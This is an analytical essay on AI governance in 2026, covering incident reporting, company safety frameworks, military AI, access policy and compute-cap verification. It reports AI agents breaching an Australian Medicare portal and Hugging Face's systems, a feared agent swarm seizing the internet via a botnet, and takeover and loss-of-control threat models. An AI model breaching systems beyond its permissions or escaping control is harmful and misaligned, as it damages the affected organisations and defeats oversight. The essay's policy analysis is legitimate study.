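The lack of published rules is a practical problem as well as a constitutional one. An AI developer in 2026 could not know what would make a model acceptable, and so could not design for it, whereas a steamboat owner in 1852 knew what pressure a boiler had to withstand. Outsiders also can't tell whether the danger was the real reason for the action. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests it was not, citing the administration's feud with Anthropic, which began when the company tried to insist on limits to military use of Claude. The Center for American Progress, though very critical, accepts that the action may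 have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a test of a model's hacking ability could help hackers or let developers train for the test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing the level of computing power or capability at which a model needs review. Developers would then at least know whether the rules applied to them.

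### Incidents that governments hear about late

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, the government could not warn anyone, check for further damage or demand changes, because it did not know about the breach.

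Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed the intrusion into its systems and shut the agents out, but it did not know whose agents they were until OpenAI told it. In both cases, the developer held the records that would have let someone else see the harm or identify its source.

The EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission could begin to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

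The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches both happened in the last weeks before the Commission could fine anyone. Even now, the Act might not cover the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and it isn't clear how far they extend to an internal prototype.

The United States is relying on older law. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic had said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how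 it designs its models.

A subpoena avoids the problem of voluntary disclosure, because a company can't simply decline. But the FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which exists to protect consumers. That power suits cases where a company has misled customers about its product's safety, but it fits less naturally when the injured party is another company or a foreign government that never bought the product. The FTC may still get useful changes, since a company that has to defend its safety claims has a reason to make them true.

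Documents also can't show everything about why a model misbehaved. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to have access to models, training data and complete transcripts, and to be able to interview staff. In the most thorough inquiries, investigators would retrain a model without parts of its data to find out which parts caused the behaviour. METR admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

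The researchers who examined the Hugging Face incident had access because OpenAI invited them. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board can enter the site of an American air crash and obtain the evidence whether or not the airline agrees. The closest equivalent for AI is the EU's AI Act, which allows the Commission to request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and to appoint independent experts to evaluate it. But the Commission has to decide to use that power, and no developer has a standing duty to admit investigators after an incident.

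Bills in Congress would fill some of these gaps. Tech Policy Press describes one that would require independent audits of the most capable systems. Another would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress of any serious incident reported to it, which would help only if someone filed a report.

### The companies' own rules

Where there is little law, managing severe risks depends more on the companies' own published plans for doing so, known as safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve of these for the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored each company against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

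Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks within the company | 20% | 75% |
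| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low scores partly reflect the choice of standard, because AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that took nuclear power and aviation decades. The peer ceiling, which is three times the median, is a better guide to what companies could do now. The gap is largest in governance, where companies could improve without a scientific breakthrough. Even so, seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

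Many frameworks leave major steps such as pausing development to the company's discretion, describing them as things it "may consider" without making clear who has the final say. Several measure risk against what competitors are doing, so every company could lower its standards as long as the others did too. Companies mostly address loss of control by describing research they hope to do. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments became weaker in later versions without clear justification.

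The scores measure companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than their practices. Scoring also involves subjective judgement, and SaferAI's staff helped write the standard behind the criteria, but these limitations don't make vague promises easier to enforce.

Enforcement matters more now that governments have begun to write the frameworks into law. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company whose framework says it "may consider" a pause can hardly be in breach for not pausing. European regulators can ask for more, since companies that sign the EU's code of practice must supply a framework that meets specified criteria.

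### The strike on a school in Minab

Military AI is where human decisions about AI can kill the most people in the shortest time. Narayanan and Kapoor leave it out because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

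The cause is much less certain, and nobody has publicly established that AI selected the school. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

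If the press reports are right, this was mostly a governance failure. Old intelligence and ignored warnings have caused wartime disasters without any AI. AI may still have made such errors harder to catch, because 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once, so each check could have taken longer than that, but a faster process needs more checkers to give each target the same attention.

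Ordinary regulation works poorly here because the government is both the user and the regulator. It holds the evidence, decides what to publish, and would have to discipline itself. The victims also can't vote in its elections. Pressure from suppliers hasn't worked either. When Anthropic sought limits on how the military could use Claude, the Pentagon refused and declared the company a supply-chain risk.

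### Where the conditions fail

| Case | Can see it | Can attribute it | Acts in time | Has authority and will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | Yes | Yes | No, 36 years | Not until 1852 |
| Self-driving cars | Mostly | Yes | Usually | Yes, through permits |
| Social media | Partly | Disputed | No | Weak |
| Withdrawal of Mythos and Fable | Yes | No known harm yet | Quickly, but after release | Strong will, disputed authority |
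| Medicare breach | Not for about three months | Yes, once informed | No | Will, but little it could do unaware |
| FTC probe | Yes, through subpoenas | Still investigating | After the incidents | Yes, within consumer law |
| EU AI Act | Through companies' reports | Largely untested | Enforceable from August 2026 | Yes, for models on the market |
| Companies' frameworks | Mainly known risks | Rarely clear who decides | At the company's discretion | Few independent checks |
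| Minab strike | Largely secret | Not publicly established | No | The state would judge itself |

Institutions most often fail by acting too late, but the delays have different causes. Congress knew for decades that steamboats were exploding but lacked the will to act. A law requiring prompt reports would not have protected steamboat passengers, but it would have helped Australia's government, which was willing to act but lacked the information.

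The political will to regulate is harder to create through legislation. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work sympathetically for Jotwell in June 2026, thinks they focus too much on resilience and too little on how AI strengthens companies that already have too much power. If he is right, regulators will find it harder to act as the industry grows. But that same month, the US government forced one of the leading developers to withdraw its best products, which complicates his argument. The government can clearly overrule an AI company, but it is much less clear whether it would do so under consistent rules and against a company it liked.

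### Learning from failure

A defender of institutions can argue that most start badly and then improve. For example, Congress replaced the ineffective law of 1838 with one that worked. The incidents of 2026 have already led to an FTC investigation, stricter procedures at OpenAI and plans for new rules in Australia. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulation is slow, which is one reason they want to keep monitoring how fast people adopt AI.

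This defence works for harms that society can survive and study. About 230 steamboats exploded in the three decades after 1816, and each explosion was a chance to learn. Stelling and colleagues observe that other high-risk industries also developed their safety practices by learning from accidents.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a disaster from which nobody recovers. Over 20 years, the total chance is about 33%. Institutions that learn only from such disasters cannot reduce that chance, because nobody could apply the lessons of the first one. But if they learn from smaller incidents and cut the yearly chance by a fifth each year, the total falls to about 9%. The figures are invented, but they show why minor breaches deserve more attention than their damage alone would justify. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

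The more closely a small incident resembles a large one, the more institutions can learn from it about preventing the large one. Small and large boilers, for example, burst for the same physical reasons. MIRI's argument about the "first critical try" implies that small incidents won't closely resemble a failure involving an AI capable of taking over. The more ordinary failures of 2026, such as leaving agents a route to the internet or ignoring an alert, are probably similar enough to larger ones for institutions to learn a good deal from them, provided that someone reports what happened.

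## Choosing policies when it is unclear which view is right

Governments have to set AI policy before anyone knows whether AI will stay under human control. Many measures would help in either case. But the two views lead to opposite conclusions about who should have the most powerful AI, and people also disagree about whether to slow its development.

### Few hands or many

Nonproliferation would limit powerful AI to a small number of developers. Governments could restrict exports of advanced chips, require a licence to build or distribute powerful models, or ban open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. This approach makes sense if AI might escape control, since officials can monitor a few developers much more closely than thousands.

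In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor tell policymakers to reject nonproliferation. They doubt that governments could enforce it, because the know-how is already widespread and better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of entry. They also think it would create new dangers. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, one flaw would expose them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. Only researchers at a few companies would have enough access to study the most capable models. Those companies would also gain power, which is a serious drawback if the main danger is people using AI for their own ends.

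Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which for them includes promoting competition and open models so that defenders have powerful AI too. They admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They don't expect a compromise to work, because widening access to AI makes it harder to contain.

Their case is weakest on biological weapons. They argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about such weapons is already online, and that restricting dangerous materials works whether or not the attacker used AI. Those arguments are fair if a model only repeats what a search would find. If it could coach a novice through the difficult steps, many more people could attempt an attack, and the restrictions on materials would have to stop all of them.

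In July 2026, AI companies argued publicly about access to models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that Anthropic had not signed an open letter in favour of open-weight models. Anthropic published its own position three days after the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with better AI than America's. He wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, but said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

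### Measures that help either way

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and describe three of them as "no regret", meaning that they would help whatever AI turns out to be. One protects society in general, for instance by supporting the free press. Another builds the capacity to respond, through technical expertise in government, transparency rules for developers and international cooperation. A third includes early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for software makers to use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Only the fourth group, which spreads access and control widely, conflicts with containing a superintelligence.

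People who worry more about loss of control want many of the same things. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law requiring developers to assess the risks of each new frontier model before training it or using it internally, disclose serious incidents, submit to outside testing, and host "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants a pause, which Amodei rejects, but supports all of these requirements in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made an argument from resilience after the Hugging Face attack, saying that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

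Governments could therefore do a good deal without settling the main dispute. They would still have to decide about access.

### A choice between two policies

Suppose a government must choose between restricting powerful AI to a few developers and allowing wide access while building resilience. The losses below are invented and include everything the government cares about, such as deaths, lost benefits and concentrated power.

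| Policy | Loss if AI is normal technology | Loss if AI is potentially uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | 30 | 40 |
| Resilience with wide access | 10 | 100 |

Let *p* be the probability that AI is potentially uncontrollable. The expected loss from restriction is 30(1 − *p*) + 40*p*, or 30 + 10*p*. For resilience with wide access, it is 10(1 − *p*) + 100*p*, or 10 + 90*p*. The two are equal when 20 = 80*p*, so *p* is 0.25 and both losses are 32.5. The government should restrict if *p* is above 0.25 and choose wide access if it is below.

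That assumes restriction works well. If it barely works, because other developers soon catch up or somebody steals the models, the loss in the uncontrollable case might be 90 instead of 40. The expected loss from restriction is then 30 + 60*p*, and the threshold rises to two thirds.

| Loss under restriction if AI is uncontrollable | Probability above which restriction is better |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.25 |
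| 70 | 0.40 |
| 90 | 0.67 |
| 100 | Never |

An official who thinks *p* is 0.3 and one who thinks it is 0.6 should both restrict access if restriction works well, and both allow wide access if it barely works. Two officials who agree that *p* is 0.5 could have reason to choose opposite policies if they disagree about how much smuggling would weaken restriction. Public argument is mostly about *p*, although the effectiveness of restriction matters as much and is easier to investigate.

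No-regret measures don't change the threshold if they help equally under both policies. If incident reporting cut all four original losses by 5, it would be well worth having, but the threshold would still be 0.25. However, officials might learn from the reports that *p* is higher or lower than they had thought.

A government could also start with wide access and restrict it later. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something like this, with policymakers cautiously promoting access for now while preparing to change course. Suppose a warning comes early enough half the time, and switching to restriction then works as well as restricting from the start. The loss from wide access in the uncontrollable case falls to 70, the average of 40 and 100, and the original threshold rises to 0.4. This reasoning suits policies that a government can reverse, such as having several competing regulators, much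 better than it suits releasing open models.

### Whether to use such probabilities at all

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no set of similar past events, such as the accidents a car insurer uses to estimate risks, and no precise model, such as the deck a poker player uses to work out the odds. Every estimate is therefore a personal judgement, and the estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The losses from a restriction are also uncertain, because nobody can reliably measure the benefits it would prevent, and people with different values would count the same outcome differently.

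They also object on political grounds, arguing that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They want policymakers to choose measures that people with many different values can accept, and that will at least do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, more harshly describes the practice as making up a number when there are too many considerations to keep in mind. One of his examples is Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%.

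Defenders reply that a probability only reports how uncertain the speaker is. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, thinks the public takes it to mean more. The probabilities people usually see, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving an operation, come from an established method, so they assume that an AI researcher's 20% does too. A client would be angry to learn that a financial adviser had guessed the chance of ruin. This is a good reason to label guesses as guesses, but policymakers may still need them.

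Policymakers can hardly avoid judging probabilities. If restriction works well in the example, choosing wide access makes sense only for someone who thinks *p* is below 0.25, even if they never write a number down. Narayanan and Kapoor can avoid such judgements for no-regret measures, but not for open models, which they concede could do harm if they are wrong about superintelligence. Recommending open models, even cautiously, implies judging that uncontrollable AI is fairly unlikely or that restriction wouldn't do much to stop it. They argue for both claims, so their position is consistent, but it still relies on the kind of judgement that a probability expresses.

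The political objection has a similar weakness, because a state that lets companies build something potentially uncontrollable also exposes people to a danger they could reasonably reject.

Past forecasts give some support to each side. Williams recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. Unlikely events sometimes happen, but the result is a reason to distrust precise numbers about AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. It does not support sceptics, though, because the forecasters underestimated AI.

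Small probabilities are especially hard to use when choosing policies. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains why the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research for AI safety. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The multiplication is correct, but no evidence supports the 0.1%, and research could increase the risk if it helped developers build stronger systems sooner. Gowers has a more modest reason for advising Tsimerman's new institute. He doesn't know how worried to be, and given the stakes he wants more people to think seriously about the risk.

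Williams, who is sceptical of the superintelligence view, reaches a related conclusion. He knows of no conclusive argument against the view, so sceptics like him must accept that it might be right. He thinks this possibility should "weigh heavily on collective decision making".

This seems right, but it doesn't settle how much weight sceptics should give the other view. A sceptic who moved from 2% to 20% would still choose wide access in the original example. The argument also applies to believers, who have no decisive case either and so should give some weight to a future in which AI was controllable all along and their restrictions gave a few companies control of it.

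### Four theses and an empty corner

Kapoor and colleagues try to take both rapid progress and slow institutions seriously. When they announced their research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in November 2026, they set out four theses:

1. Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
2. The speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than progress in capability will.
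3. Existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform.
4. Society needs many defences against AI risks. Alignment is only one of them, and resilience, now the most neglected, must become central.

Kapoor and colleagues place their view on a chart whose two axes show how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Those who see the power and ignore the bottlenecks are "technological determinists". Many AI chief executives belong in this group, and so, they say, do some of the industry's fiercest critics, because those critics focus on slowing capability. People in the opposite corner treat today's professions and rules as fixed and expect technology to fit round them. STABL argues that more people should take both AI's power and the bottlenecks seriously.

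In medicine, for example, a determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while someone with the opposite view answers that clinical trials take years. STABL would then involve asking whether trials could become faster, perhaps by testing drugs in computer simulations.

The chart is more useful for choosing research topics than for deciding about access. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is one reason they look beyond nonproliferation and alignment. In the example, this means believing that restriction barely works. That could be true, but it is a forecast about enforcement, and a reader could accept all four theses and still reject it.

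They are also a little unfair to people who want a slowdown. If institutions adapt slowly, slower capability progress gives them more time. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can provide valuable time, and object mainly when people make preserving the status quo a goal in itself.

### Slowing down, or stopping

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn that AI could soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They write that industry, government and society may need the option of buying time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask the American government to support international work on the engineering and rules needed to "deliberately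 pace the frontier".

The letter asks for the means to slow down if this ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It does not call for a slowdown, which probably helped it attract senior signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientists of Anthropic and Meta AI. It had 1,171 signatories at an early stage and 1,324 when Willison wrote about it on 2 August. Some want more than the letter requests. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

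"Pacing" can mean many things, but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed, in one country or worldwide. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers pacing more sensible than a pause, which might end with AI progress resuming in worse conditions. But he complains that no one knows what pacing would involve in practice, and fears that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first.

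In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down now and not earlier because models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He says that trying to learn from them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He considers today's models very informative and thinks one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

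His company, Anthropic, is starting with a small step in this direction. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law to set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He says Amodei is offering to slow to about 85, when the only safe option is to stop.

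The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time such measures would gain. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the estimate for a cap on compute, or computing power, and the other estimates are Lifland's.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one large training run by six weeks while research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research |
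| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months to full automation of AI research |
| Cap of 15% on compute for improving capabilities, from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

The figures come from the group's own modelling. Lifland stresses how uncertain the estimates for the longer waiting period are, and he thinks the first figure is slightly too low. The six-week delay achieves so little because researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the next training run uses all of them at once.

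Larsen and Dean think even a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable. One candidate is Plan S, MIRI's proposal for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Lifland wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If China insisted on racing, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland and colleagues answer that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. This would reduce the risk Amodei describes, but Chinese companies could still catch up through their own research.

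Suppose the earlier example also included a halt, with a loss of 60 if AI is normal technology, because people would miss out on medicine and growth, and 15 if AI is potentially uncontrollable. Its expected loss is 60 − 45*p*, which is lower than that of restriction that works well only when *p* is above about 0.55. Someone as pessimistic as MIRI should therefore prefer the halt, while someone who puts *p* at 0.3 should prefer restriction and keep the halt in reserve. If restriction barely works, the halt is the best of the three policies when *p* is above about 0.37.

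Slowing AI down is also different from keeping it in few hands. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company under a cap would cut the share of its compute used to improve capabilities from 66% to 20% and raise the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. More people could then use existing models, while better ones would take longer to arrive. Someone who fears concentrated power could support this kind of cap and still oppose a ban on open models.

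### Checking a limit on computing power

A cap does little unless someone can check that it is being followed. Reuel and colleagues place this kind of problem under technical AI governance. They say engineering can support rules by identifying where one is needed, informing the choice between possible rules, and providing the means to enforce one. They also warn against expecting technical fixes to settle questions that are really political.

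Dean and Larsen's full proposal describes what enforcement would involve. A company would log every job its chips ran, with the chip type, the time used and the person or agent responsible. It would convert the totals into a common unit, sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and publish each group's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the shares.

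Suppose a company has 100,000 identical chips. In two weeks they provide 33.6 million chip-hours, so a 15% cap allows about 5 million for improving capabilities. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, another 2 million chip-hours could go undetected. A company that reported exactly 15% might really be using 21%, two fifths more than the cap allows. To be sure that actual use stayed within 15%, a regulator would have to set the reported limit at 9%.

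A company could evade a cap on capabilities research by mislabelling its work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say that a definition must hold up against such relabelling. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. A cap based on such a definition would also restrict some safety research, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

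A company could also use chips the auditor doesn't know about. Lifland points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that this would defeat nearly any slowdown rule, including a waiting period, since the company could run the forbidden model on the hidden chips. Governments therefore need to know where the chips are. Reuel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that advanced chips under American export controls were easy to smuggle, and that nobody could determine a chip's location after export.

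One possible way to check a chip's location is to time how long it takes to answer a trusted server. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip's owner can delay the answer but can't speed it up. The method also needs an identity code that is hard to fake, or another chip near the server could answer instead.

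Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is doing. Reuel and colleagues suggest that a secure part of the chip could sign a record of the program it ran, but the software for this isn't ready. A developer could also save copies of a model at intervals during training, and inspectors could repeat part of the training on neutral computers to check that the result matches. This is difficult because training involves randomness and because it is hard to find computers that both sides trust. Tools like these could also let a government spy on people who use chips for legitimate purposes, so Reuel and colleagues suggest designs that provide proof only when the chip's owner chooses to give it.

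A complete halt on AI training may be technically easier to verify than a limit, but a limit would let some training continue. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, compares checks that chips only run permitted, finished models with checks that training stays within an agreed limit, and warns against putting most of the effort into the first kind. If governments could verify only a halt when a crisis came, they would have to choose between a halt and a limit they couldn't enforce.

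Engineering in turn depends on rules. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute figures in documents that carry penalties for false reporting, starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB-53 requires and later perhaps financial disclosures. Without a penalty, a company that wanted to cheat would have little reason to log its work honestly. Rules also matter for safety techniques that require money or time, because a company that adopts one alone may fall behind.

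Amodei thinks companies also have reasons to adopt safety practices without a law. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's success, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that cost little. He wants legislation for a slowdown, which could make a company lose its lead.
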